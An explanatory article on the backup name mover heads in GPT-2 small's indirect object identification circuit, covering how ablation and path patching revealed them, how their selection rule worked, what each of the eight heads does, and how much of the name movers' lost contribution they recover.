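# Backup name mover heads in GPT-2 small's indirect object identification circuit

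## The task, the circuit and how a head is knocked out

Backup name mover heads are eight small components of GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They normally contribute little to the model's output, but they take over part of one narrow grammatical task when researchers disable three other components, the name mover heads. In this task, GPT-2 small continues the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how the model arrives at that name in *Interpretability in the Wild*, and found the backup heads in the process. Their study belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which computations inside a trained network produce its behaviour.

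### GPT-2 small and its attention heads

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). To predict the next token, it computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads (144 in total) and one MLP (multilayer perceptron), a feed-forward network that works on each token position separately. The label 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

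Every token position has its own vector of 768 numbers, called the residual stream. It starts as the sum of two vectors, one for the token and one for its position. Each head and each MLP then reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so the final vector is the sum of the two starting vectors and all of these outputs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) sets out this description and shows that the heads in a layer work independently, each adding its own term to the sum. In the experiments below, a researcher can therefore replace one head's term with another vector and run the rest of the model.

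Heads are the only components that move information from one position to another. At position i, a head's output is

h(x)ᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, and Aᵢⱼ is the share of its attention that the head gives to position j from position i. The formula has two separable parts. The attention shares A come from comparing a "query" vector at position i with "key" vectors at position i and the positions before it. This is the QK part, and it settles where the head looks. The matrix product W_O W_V is the OV part, and it settles what the head writes once it has looked. Two heads can thus look at the same word and write opposite things about it, which does happen in this task.

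After the last layer, the model rescales the residual stream (layer normalization) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U to get the logits. The logit for "Mary" is the dot product of the rescaled stream with the vector for "Mary" in that matrix.

### The task and its score

Wang and colleagues named the task indirect object identification (IOI). In the example prompt, "Mary" is the indirect object (IO) and "John" is the subject, which occurs twice, at positions S1 and S2. The model makes its prediction at the last token, "to", which is labeled END. The researchers generated prompts by filling 15 sentence templates from a list of 100 English first names and a short list of places and objects, all one token long. They used each template with the two opening names in both orders, so a rule such as "repeat the first name" cannot solve the task.

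Their main measure is the logit difference:

logit difference = logit(IO) − logit(S)

A positive value means the model gives the right name the higher score. Across 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56. The IO name scored above the subject's name in 99.3% of prompts, and its mean probability was 49%.

The last two figures are consistent because they measure different things. A logit difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John" (e to the power 3.56), but it does not determine how much probability goes to words that are not names. *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a worked replication in TransformerLens, a software library for this kind of research, reports probabilities of 70% for "Mary", 4.7% for "the", 4.5% for "John" and 4.1% for "them" on a nearly identical prompt. The logit difference compares only the two names, so it isolates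 the choice between them from the question of whether a name should come next.

The logit difference is also preferable because, apart from the final rescaling, it is a linear function of the residual stream, so the heads' contributions can be added together. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends measures of this kind for exploratory work. Probabilities can barely change and then jump after a modest change in the logits, and accuracy misses partial effects.

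A head can increase the logit difference by raising the logit for "Mary" or lowering the logit for "John", and the measure does not distinguish the two. Averaging also hides how widely the difference varies between prompts. It ranges from 1.72 to 5.77 across the eight prompts in the TransformerLens replication.

### The circuit

A simple procedure is enough to solve the task:

1. Identify the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John).
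2. Remove any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads that together carry out something close to this procedure. They call a set of components and the connections between them a circuit, and they sort the heads in this one into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Acts at | Looks mainly at | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
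| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | S1 | Signal that "John" is a repeat, and where it first stood |
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | The token after S1 ("went") | S1 | Copy "John" one position along |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | The token after S1 | Give the same signal as the duplicate token heads by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
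| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO | Raise the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | END | IO | Lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover heads | Eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | END | Varies | Small until the name movers are gone |

On the example prompt, the early heads detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. The S-inhibition heads move this information to the final "to". From that position, they place an average of 0.51 of their attention on S2, and their output enters the query vectors of the name movers. Without this signal, the name movers would divide their attention among the earlier names. With it, they place an average of 0.59 of their attention on the IO name and copy that name to the output.

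The S-inhibition heads pass on which name to avoid and which position to avoid, and position is the stronger signal. Wang and colleagues separated the two by replacing these heads' outputs with outputs from altered prompts. When the name was random but the position was correct, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When the name was correct but the position was that of the wrong opening name, it fell to −0.99, which means the model on average scored "John" above "Mary".

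Two tests provide evidence that name movers copy names. First, the more attention a name mover pays to a name, the more strongly its output points towards that name's logit (a correlation above 0.81 over 500 samples). The second test examines the OV part alone. Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP and multiplied it by the head's OV matrix, as if the head were giving that position its full attention. They converted the result to logits and checked whether the same name was among the top five. The copy score is the percentage of 1,000 samples in which it was. All three name movers score above 95%, while an average head scores below 20%.

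A head's copy score measures what it would write if it attended to a name. It doesn't measure whether the head attends to the right name, which depends on the QK part and on the S-inhibition heads. The two negative name movers attend to the IO name just as the name movers do, but they write the opposite of it. Reversing the sign of their OV matrices gives a copy score of 98%, against 12% for an average head. Later research explains this behavior as copy suppression, in which a head lowers a token's score because the model already predicts it and it appears earlier in the text.

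The circuit contains only attention heads and doesn't describe what the MLPs do, though the model needs them for the task. Removing any single MLP other than the first leaves performance largely intact, but removing all the MLPs after the first lowers the logit difference to −1.1.

### Knocking out a head

To knock out (or ablate) a head, a researcher replaces its output with a vector that carries no information about the particular prompt, and recomputes everything that comes after it. The result depends on the replacement. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a paper on attention heads in reasoning models, offers a convenient way to see why. It splits a head's output on a prompt x into two terms:

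output(x) = μ + δ(x)

Here μ is the head's average output over a reference set of prompts, and δ(x) is the difference between its output on prompt x and that average. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, which removes both terms. Mean ablation replaces it with μ, which removes only δ(x).

Wang and colleagues chose mean ablation over zero ablation. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on a head's average output as a constant offset, so removing that average can disturb the model in ways unrelated to the task. They also found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

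Wang and colleagues averaged head outputs over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Kate gave a drink to". No name repeats in these sentences, and no single name is the right answer. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so a duplicate token head's average output over IOI prompts would still signal the repetition, and the knockout would leave in place some of what it should remove.

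They also computed a separate average for each template. The same token position may hold a verb in one template and a noun in another, so an average over all templates would obscure the sentence's grammar. With separate averages, knocking out head 9.9 removes the information that the name is "Mary" but keeps the information that a name comes next. The remaining information should favour names in general, and "Mary" and "John" about equally.

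Wang and colleagues used the same operation to test the whole circuit. When they knocked out everything outside it, 87% of the logit difference remained.

Other studies replace a head's output in other ways. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) uses the term counterfactual mean ablation for replacing it with an average over a different set of prompts, as in the IOI work, and resample ablation for replacing it with the head's output on one other prompt drawn at random. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-tested the IOI circuit among others and found that scores for how well a circuit reproduces the full model change considerably with seemingly minor details of the ablation. Percentages from zero ablation and mean ablation should therefore not be compared as if they measured the same thing.

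### Direct and total effect

A head's output contributes directly to the logits through the residual stream, and it may also change the outputs of later heads that read it. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines these effects in terms of causal inference. The total effect of altering a component is the resulting change in the model's output, including any changes that spread through the rest of the network. The direct effect is the part that travels straight from the component to the output, and the indirect effect is the part that travels by all other routes. Knocking out a head measures its total effect.

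A head's direct contribution can differ greatly from the total effect of removing it. In the TransformerLens replication, head 9.9 directly contributes 2.99 of a logit difference of 3.55, so removing it would leave about 0.57 if nothing else changed. When the replication sets the head's output at END to zero, however, the logit difference falls only to 2.92, a total effect of 0.63. The drop is this small because later components, including some backup heads, change their outputs once 9.9 is gone. A researcher who looked only at the knockout would conclude that the head hardly matters.

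The figure of 2.99 comes from direct logit attribution, which applies the final rescaling from the intact run to the head's output, then takes the dot product of the result with W_U[IO] − W_U[S], the direction in the residual stream that separates the two names. McGrath and colleagues use a similar calculation for the logit of the most likely token. Direct logit attribution is quick, but it counts only what the head itself writes along the direction that separates the names. If an MLP transforms the head's output into something useful, the method credits that contribution to the MLP.

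### Path patching, step by step

Wang and colleagues measured direct effects with a different technique, which they introduced under the name path patching. It compares two prompts, an original one and a new one that has the same template but three unrelated names. For the path from head 9.9 to the logits, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and on "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Kate gave a drink to". Store the output of every head in both runs.
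2. Run the original prompt again. At END, replace the output of 9.9 with the one stored from the new prompt. Hold each of the other 143 heads at its stored output from the original prompt. Recompute the MLPs and layer normalizations as usual.
3. Save the final residual stream from this run.
4. Run the original prompt once more, insert the saved state and read off the logits.
5. Compare the logit difference with that of the intact model, and average the change over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

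When the path ends at the logits, step 4 only applies the final normalization and the unembedding matrix. If the path ends earlier, for example at the query vector of a name mover, the model recomputes everything after the query, and the change in the logits shows how much the head matters through that one connection. Wang and colleagues found the S-inhibition heads this way after they had found the name movers.

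"Interpretability in the Wild" patched the path from each head to the logits, one head at a time. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, and patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. The paper named the first group "name movers" and the second "negative name movers" after testing their attention and copying.

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) later extended the method to any set of paths through a network. Each path from input to output gets its own copy of the input, and the researcher changes the copies that feed the paths under test. The paper shows that this is a deterministic form of the path-specific effect that Judea Pearl defined in causal statistics.

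In the second step of the procedure, all the other heads stay at their stored outputs, so none of them can react to the change in 9.9. Path patching on the intact model therefore measures what a head contributes while every other head behaves normally. The MLPs and layer normalizations can still react, and their response counts as part of the direct effect. If a head's contribution grows only after another head is knocked out, this test will show only its small, ordinary effect. Revealing the growth requires knocking out the other head, recomputing the later heads, and then measuring direct effects again in the altered model.

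## How the backup heads were found

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads while checking whether their list of name movers was complete. Each class of head in the circuit has several members that do much the same job, which suggested that the model performs parts of the task redundantly. Path patching might therefore have missed some name movers. They knocked out 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 together and measured the logit difference again.

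Knocking out the three name mover heads reduced the average logit difference by only 5%, or about 0.18 from 3.56, which surprised the researchers. These heads had the largest positive direct effects of any in the model, so if the other heads had behaved as before, the model should have lost most of its preference for "Mary".

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) later repeated the knockout in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the same three heads lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, a drop of 11%. Their ablation sets outputs to zero, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 5%. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) reports the same pattern for 128 pairs of names in four sentence frames, with the opening names in both orders. In those tests the backup heads look fairly unimportant while the name movers are working and become important when the name movers are knocked out.

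### Measuring the direct effects again

The small drop showed that something was making up for the missing heads. To find out what, Wang and colleagues repeated the path patching from each head to the logits, this time in the model without its name movers. Path patching fixes the other heads at their stored outputs, which now came from a model where those heads had already responded to the removal. The test therefore measured each head's direct effect with the name movers gone.

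Wang and colleagues ranked the heads by the size of their effect before and after the knockout and compared the two rankings. In the intact model, the three name movers and the two negative name movers have the largest effects. After the knockout, the main contributors are heads that previously had only a slight positive effect. One negative name mover, 10.7, now raises the logit difference, and the other lowers it by less than before. The S-inhibition heads also have a positive direct effect. Wang and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear why and how this compensation happens.

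Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, report the total effects of individual heads rather than their direct effects. They replaced one head's output at a time with its output on a three-name prompt and let everything after it recompute. They did this on 1,000 pairs of prompts, both with the name movers intact and with them ablated. A positive effect means that the head helps the model prefer the right name.

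| Head | Change in total effect once the name movers are ablated |
|---|---|
| 11.2 | +0.60 (from −0.36 to +0.24) |
| 10.2 | +0.26 (from +0.05 to +0.31) |
| 10.6 | +0.10 |
| 11.9 | +0.07 |
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.10 | 0.02 or less in either direction |
| 10.7 (negative name mover) | +1.52 (from −1.25 to +0.27) |

Head 11.2 works against the right answer in the intact model and for it after the name movers are ablated. Heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 matter about as much before the ablation as after it, even though all three are on Wang and colleagues' list of backup heads. These results are compatible with the 2022 ranking, which recorded the size of each head's direct effect after the ablation, not how much that effect had grown. A total effect also includes the reactions of later heads, which can cancel part of what a head writes. A place on the list is therefore weak evidence that a head became more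 important when the name movers were ablated.

### Why the intact model did not reveal them

Suppose a backup head adds 0.1 to the logit difference in the intact model and would add 0.5 if the name movers were gone. When the researcher patches name mover 9.9, path patching holds the backup head at 0.1, so it can't respond. When the researcher patches the backup head itself, the name movers are working normally, and the test correctly measures an effect of 0.1. Neither test detects the additional 0.4 that the head would add without the name movers.

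A more sensitive measurement of the same kind would not necessarily help. Gong and colleagues prove that a model can contain a perfectly dormant backup and a component irrelevant to the task that, in the intact model, have the same activation, the same derivative of the output with respect to that activation, and the same effect when ablated alone. Any score computed from these measurements must be the same for both components, and only removing the primary heads distinguishes them. The proof concerns an extreme case, since the heads that Wang and colleagues found were not perfectly dormant. They had slight positive effects before the primary heads were removed, but those effects gave little reason to single them out.

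Activation patching is simpler and lets later heads respond, but it also has trouble with the backup heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared two versions of it. In the usual version, the researcher runs the model on an IOI prompt and replaces one head's output with its output from a three-name prompt. In the reverse version, the researcher runs the model on the three-name prompt and inserts the head's output from the IOI prompt. The usual test measures how much performance drops without the head's normal output when everything else is working, while the reverse test measures what the head can do when the rest of the model has no information about the right answer.

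Inserting a head's output and replacing it have effects of very different sizes when other heads can do the same job. Inserting the output of head 9.9 raises the logit difference by 2.575, but replacing it lowers the logit difference by only 0.294. The four backup heads that most resemble name movers rank between 4th and 12th of the model's 144 heads on the insertion test, and between 15th and 128th on the replacement test.

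If the researchers had switched to the reverse test, they would have missed other parts of the circuit. A three-name prompt contains no repeated name, so the heads that detect repetition have nothing to detect when the rest of the model is processing such a prompt. All nine duplicate token, previous token and induction heads rank in the top 26 on the usual test, but only head 5.5 does on the reverse test.

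Finding the backup heads therefore depended on removing the right group of heads at once. Wang and colleagues tried removing these three because they had already established that all three copied names. They did not search through the 487,344 ways to choose three heads out of 144. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that a search guided by a prior idea of what the components do does not scale well and is no longer standard practice.

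### The selection rule

Wang and colleagues describe their choice of heads in two ways. In the main text, they write that they selected the eight heads with the highest direct influence on the logit difference after the knockout. In an appendix, they write that they "arbitrarily chose to keep" eight heads that met two conditions:

1. The head was not already a member of another class in the circuit.
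2. Its direct effect on the logit difference after the knockout was above 2%.

If the 2% refers to the intact model's average of 3.56, the cut-off is about 0.07.

The appendix gives the more exact account. Taken literally, the main text's rule would count an S-inhibition head, or even 10.7, as a backup head if its direct effect were large enough. The appendix excludes these heads because they already have another label, yet an S-inhibition head that directly favours the right name after the knockout is doing what a backup head does. The backup class is therefore defined partly by which heads Wang and colleagues had not already labelled.

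The rule also does not require a head's effect to grow after the knockout. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and in an earlier layer than 10.0. Heads in the same layer work independently of each other, so the knockout leaves the outputs of 9.0 and 9.7 exactly the same. Their direct effects can still change, because the later MLPs and the final rescaling act on a different residual stream. The two heads are on the list because their contributions exceeded the cut-off once the name movers were knocked out.

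Gong and colleagues provide a rough check on how far the list differs from one based on growth. They ranked the 141 heads other than the name movers by how much their direct contribution changed after the knockout, and compared the ranking with the eight documented backup heads. The ROC-AUC was 0.971, meaning that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head about 97% of the time. A score of 1 would mean that all eight ranked at the top. The score may fall short of 1 partly because the negative name movers' effects also shift towards the right answer, but the 2022 rule excludes those heads.

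A rule based on growth would recover much of the list, but its boundary depends on the threshold, the order in which Wang and colleagues named the classes, and which heads they removed. A different knockout could bring different heads above 2%. The eight heads also differ in what they attend to and what they write, which is another reason to treat "backup name mover" as a description of how a head scored in one experiment rather than as a natural kind of component.

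Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the backup heads are individually the least important to the task of any in the circuit, and that the exact choice of backup heads does not significantly change the circuit's behaviour. This is plausible as long as the name movers are working. They also tested a simpler circuit with no backup heads or negative name movers and with fewer induction and duplicate token heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's was 0.46 away. A circuit without any of the eight backup heads can therefore match the intact model's performance at least as well. This is less reassuring for anyone studying the compensation itself, because the choice of backup heads should matter most when the name movers are missing.

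### Disagreements over the list

The appendix lists heads 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2 and 11.9, and most later work uses the same list. *ObserverBench* (2026), which uses the circuit to test predictions about the effects of interventions, and *Mechanistic Tomography* both give these eight heads.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) label seven heads in layers 10 and 11 as backup name movers. They attribute the labels to Wang and colleagues, but one of the seven, 11.6, is not in the 2022 appendix. They leave 9.0 and 9.7 out of their measurements because the name movers in layer 9 cannot affect other heads in the same layer. Counting those two would make nine backup heads.

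The label is probably a mistake. Ahmad and colleagues present their set of heads as the published circuit, but it also differs from that circuit in layers 0 to 8, where they count 10 heads and Wang and colleagues' circuit has 13.

Their measurements nevertheless suggest that 11.6 could be called a backup name mover. They gradually changed the signal that 9.6 and 9.9 carry about the correct name, from its normal value through a neutral midpoint to its opposite, and recorded how each later head's contribution to the logit difference changed. On their fitted line, the contribution of 11.6 rises by about 0.058 as the signal falls from normal to neutral. This is larger than the response they found for 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 or 11.9, which make up half of the accepted list. Since 11.6 belongs to no other class, its absence from that list implies that its direct effect after the 2022 knockout was at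 most 2%. A rule based on response to the name movers could well have included 11.6 and left out some of the listed heads.

The terminology also varies. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024), which classifies heads from their weights alone, refers to a "backup negative mover head" among those Wang and colleagues identified. The 2022 circuit has no such class, and all eight backup heads share one label regardless of the sign of their output.

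## What each of the eight heads does

The backup heads behave in four different ways, and only half of them closely resemble name movers. Wang and colleagues examined them with the same plots they had used for the name movers, which set a head's attention to a name against its score for that name:

score for name N = h(x) · W_U[N]

Here h(x) is the head's output at END and W_U[N] is the unembedding vector of the name N. Each prompt gives one point for the IO name and one for the subject's name. The attention for the subject's name is the sum of the attention on S1 and S2.

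A head copies the name it attends to if the score rises with attention, and suppresses that name if the score falls as attention increases. The position of the points along the attention axis shows which name the head attends to most. The scores omit the model's final rescaling, so they show the direction of a head's output but not the exact change in the logits.

| Heads | Looks mainly at | Writes |
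|---|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | IO, like a name mover | The IO name |
| 10.2, 11.9 | IO and S1 equally | Both names |
| 11.2 | S1 | Mostly the subject's name |
| 9.7 | S2 | Against the subject's name, according to the appendix |

These descriptions apply to the model before the knockout. The paper shows plots for four of the heads, including 10.10 and 10.2, and describes the others only in words. Wang and colleagues note that they did not investigate the differences thoroughly.

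The paper also gives two accounts of 9.7. The main text describes a head that seems to track the subjects of clauses and copies S2, while the appendix reports that 9.7 attends to S2 and "writes negatively". The head attends to S2 in both accounts, but the sign of its output differs. Copying "John" would lower the logit difference, while writing against it would raise the difference.

The appendix's account fits the other evidence better. Wang and colleagues chose the backup heads from those that favoured the right answer after the knockout, and removing 9.7 in a later test made the circuit worse at the task. If 9.7 simply copied "John", it should have favoured the wrong answer, and removing it should have improved the circuit.

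### How a head that copies the wrong name can help

A head that adds equally to the logits for "Mary" and "John" makes both names more likely but leaves the logit difference unchanged. A head that adds more to "John" lowers the difference. The descriptions of 10.2, 11.9 and 11.2 therefore do not explain why these heads help after the knockout.

They do roughly match the total effects that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured in the intact model, where 10.2 hardly mattered and 11.2 worked against the right answer. Both heads helped once the name movers were removed, so their behaviour, or how the rest of the model uses their output, must have changed.

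The best-supported explanation is that the backup heads' attention changes. *Copy Suppression* (2023), a study centred on one of GPT-2 small's negative name movers, examined how the name movers' outputs affect the queries of heads in layers 10 and 11. For 141 names, it combined each name mover's OV matrix with each later head's QK matrix to estimate how, for example, a name mover's copy of "Mary" changes the later head's tendency to attend to "Mary". The paper concludes that the name movers' outputs keep backup heads from attending to the IO name. Ablating the name movers removes this influence, so the backup heads attend to the IO name more.

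A change in attention alone could be enough, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a head copies whatever it attends to, adding 4 to a name's logit per unit of attention. If it gives "Mary" and "John" 0.2 each, it adds 0.8 to both logits and contributes nothing to the difference. If the knockout raises its attention to "Mary" to 0.35 and lowers its attention to "John" to 0.15, it adds 1.4 to the "Mary" logit and 0.6 to the "John" logit. The head now contributes 0.8 to the logit difference, even though its weights and its way of copying haven't changed.

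On this account, the name movers were already affecting the backup heads in the intact model. This is compatible with what Ahmad and colleagues found: seven of the ten later heads they could test respond to the name movers' signal by opposing it in a fixed, roughly linear way.

A shift in attention can explain backup behavior only in the layer 10 and 11 heads. The layer 10 heads can respond only to the loss of 9.6 and 9.9, while the layer 11 heads can respond to the loss of all three name movers and to changes in the layer 10 heads. The knockout doesn't change the outputs of 9.0 and 9.7. Head 9.0 already copies the IO name, which explains its positive effect. Head 9.7 may help by lowering the score of "John", as the appendix suggests.

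The weight analysis shows that the name movers can reduce later heads' attention to the IO name, but it does not measure how much the attention of 10.2, 11.9 or 11.2 shifts on actual IOI prompts. Wang and colleagues' descriptions don't show this either, because they cover only the intact model.

The MLPs might also contribute, since path patching includes their response in a head's direct effect and the plots leave it out. An MLP could turn a head output that contains both names into support for one of them, but there is no evidence here that this happens for the backup heads.

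The backup heads as a group favour the right answer even before the knockout. Gong and colleagues found that the eight heads together directly contribute 0.57 to the logit difference in the intact model. Individual contributions differ, and a head such as 11.2 may be lowering the total.

### How much each head matters

Wang and colleagues measured the importance of individual heads with a test they call minimality. A circuit passes if every head in it makes a noticeable difference in at least one situation. For a head v, they chose a set K of other heads to remove from the circuit and calculated:

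minimality score = |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

C is the circuit, and F is its average logit difference when everything outside it is knocked out.

Wang and colleagues tested six of the backup heads by first removing the three name movers, which left the circuit with a logit difference of 2.11, and then removing the backup heads one after another. They tested the other two, 9.0 and 11.9, with the negative name movers removed as well.

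| Head removed | Logit difference before | Logit difference after | Drop | Drop as a share of 3.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.23 | 6.5% |
| 10.6 | 1.88 | 1.65 | 0.23 | 6.5% |
| 10.2 | 1.65 | 1.49 | 0.16 | 4.5% |
| 10.1 | 1.49 | 1.37 | 0.12 | 3.4% |
| 11.2 | 1.37 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 11.8% |
| 9.7 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 3.9% |
| 9.0 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 1.1% |
| 11.9 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 1.1% |

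Head 11.2 matters most in this test, although it pushes the intact model towards the wrong name. Head 9.0 behaves like a name mover in the intact model but barely matters here. Resemblance to a name mover before the knockout is therefore a poor predictor of how much a backup head helps afterwards.

The result for 11.2 also qualifies Wang and colleagues' remark that the backup heads are individually the least important in the circuit. Its minimality score of 0.42 is higher than those of the name movers, which are 0.36 for 9.9, 0.35 for 10.0 and 0.20 for 9.6. The score for 9.6 comes from a change in the other direction, since removing it after the other two name movers raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11. The minimality score uses the absolute value of the change, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a head helps.

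These comparisons need some caution because Wang and colleagues removed the heads under different conditions. When they removed the name movers, all the backup heads were still available to compensate. By the time they removed 11.2, seven other heads were already gone. Each score includes the effect of changes in the remaining heads, so a different order of removal could give different scores.

Heads 9.0 and 11.9 are just above the 1% minimum that Wang and colleagues report for the circuit. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) lists 11.3 in place of 9.0 but does not mark 11.3 as an addition to the 2022 circuit, although it marks other added heads that way. The substitution may be an error.

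### What the weights show

A head's weights provide a way to check whether it copies names in general or only appears to do so on IOI prompts. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* introduces a method for this called MAPS (Mapping Attention head ParameterS). It requires no prompts and does not run the full model. For each head, it calculates a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary:

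M = E W_VO U

E contains the vectors for the input tokens, W_VO is the head's OV matrix and U is the unembedding matrix. The entry in row s and column t estimates how much the head would raise the score of token t if it attended to token s. For heads after the first layer, the method starts by passing the input vectors through the model's first MLP, as Wang and colleagues did when they calculated copy scores.

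To test for name copying, MAPS uses 132 names that are each a single token in GPT-2's vocabulary. It looks up each name's row in the head's table and checks whether the highest entry is for the name itself. A head's score is the proportion of names that pass, and MAPS classifies the head as a name copier if the score is at least 15%, or about 20 names. To test for suppression, it reverses the signs in the table and repeats the check.

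Requiring the top entry is stricter than Wang and colleagues' copy score, but the 15% threshold is low, so a head can be labelled a "name copier" even if it copies only a minority of names. Few of the classifications are probably due to chance. When the researchers applied the method to 1,200 random matrices modelled on the larger GPT-2 xl, only five passed the threshold for any tested operation, compared with 250 of the trained model's heads.

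In GPT-2 small, MAPS classifies all three name movers as name copiers and both negative name movers as name suppressors. It also finds 21 other name copiers, including six of the eight backup heads. The paper describes the two that MAPS misses as a backup mover and a "backup negative mover".

The backup negative mover is probably 9.7, the only backup head that Wang and colleagues describe as writing negatively. If so, the weights do not confirm that 9.7 suppresses names in general. It might instead respond to information that earlier heads added at S2, such as the signal that "John" is a repeat. MAPS could not detect this, because its table starts from isolated tokens.

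The other seven backup heads all copy names according to the 2022 descriptions, and MAPS confirms this for six of them. So the heads that copy "Mary", the heads that copy both names and the head that prefers "John" appear to have similar OV parts. They differ mainly in where they attend, which depends on the QK part and on signals from earlier heads. This supports the attention-based explanation of how 10.2, 11.9 and 11.2 could begin to help, since a head that can copy any name only needs to attend to the right one.

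Copying names is not enough to identify a backup head. MAPS finds 24 name copiers among GPT-2 small's 144 heads, including the name movers, and 15 of the 24 are neither name movers nor backup heads. To check whether these 15 really copy names, the researchers ran the model with each head's attention restricted to the name. The copying they measured closely matched the scores calculated from the heads' weights (a correlation of 0.94).

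How often head 8.11 copies a name depends heavily on the context. Its weights give it a copying score of 0.88, well above the threshold, but it is not part of the IOI circuit. When the researchers let it attend freely, it copied the name in 23% of cases on the prompt "This is a document about" followed by a name, and in 92% of cases on a prompt that gave examples of names being repeated.

In another task, *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024) identifies 8.11 as the main head that moves the capital letters of a phrase into its acronym. The other heads it identifies as doing this include name mover 9.9 and backup head 10.10.

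## How much of the lost logit difference comes back

Gong and colleagues reported in 2026 that when the three name movers are removed, the rest of GPT-2 small makes up for almost 90% of their direct contribution to the logit difference. The eight backup heads supply about half of that compensation. These figures cannot be calculated from the 5% fall in logit difference that Wang and colleagues reported in 2022, because it measures only the net loss after the other components had responded.

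### Net fall and recovery

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give a simple formula for the compensation that follows the removal of a head:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect on that logit. In the paper's example, a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, the amount that later components restore.

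The same calculation works for the logit difference. Written without the minus signs, it is:

recovery = direct effect removed − net fall in the logit difference

Recovery is negative when removing a helpful head lowers the logit difference by more than the head's direct effect. Later components must then be contributing less without it, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage. Compensation and breakage can happen at the same time, so the formula measures only their net effect.

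The 5% in the 2022 paper is the net fall in logit difference, about 0.18 from 3.56. Calculating the recovery also requires the combined direct effect of the name movers, which Wang and colleagues plot head by head but do not total in the text. If that effect were 2, the recovery would be 1.82, or 91% of the loss. If it were 3, the recovery would be 2.82, or 94%. If it were only 0.18, there would be no recovery.

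The 95% is the share of the original logit difference that the model still has, not the share of the loss that the backup heads restored. It includes any part that the name movers never supplied, and components other than the backup heads also help maintain it.

A small net fall in logit difference can understate the importance of the removed heads. On the prompts that Gong and colleagues used, removing the name movers lowers the logit difference by 0.28, while removing the S-inhibition heads lowers it by 1.31 and removing the induction heads by 1.34. Yet the S-inhibition and induction heads matter largely because they affect where the name movers attend.

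### Where the recovery comes from

Gong and colleagues used direct logit attribution to measure each group's direct contribution to the logit difference before and after removing the name movers. They took the final rescaling from the same run as the head's output. The figures are averages over four sets of prompts. The row for everything other than attention heads is the total minus the heads' contributions.

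| Part of the model | Intact | Without the name movers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backup heads | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.17 |
| Everything else (MLPs, embeddings, biases) | +0.26 | +0.22 | −0.04 |
| Logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

If nothing had responded to the loss of the name movers, the logit difference would have dropped by their direct effect of 2.52, to 0.06, and the model would have had almost no preference between "Mary" and "John". It dropped by only 0.28, to 2.29. The recovery is therefore 2.52 − 0.28 = 2.24, or 89% of the lost direct effect.

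The backup heads' direct contribution roughly triples after the knockout. This increase of 1.11 offsets 44% of the direct loss and accounts for about half of the total recovery. The other 133 heads together contribute slightly more to the recovery. Their combined effect lowers the logit difference in the intact model but raises it after the knockout. This group includes the two negative name movers, and *Copy Suppression* attributes 39% of the self-repair among later heads to them.

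The rise averages 0.14 per backup head. Head 10.6 is typical: its contribution goes from 0.07 to 0.21, while that of a randomly chosen comparison head stays near zero. The varied results for individual heads in the 2022 minimality test suggest that the rise differs greatly among the eight backup heads.

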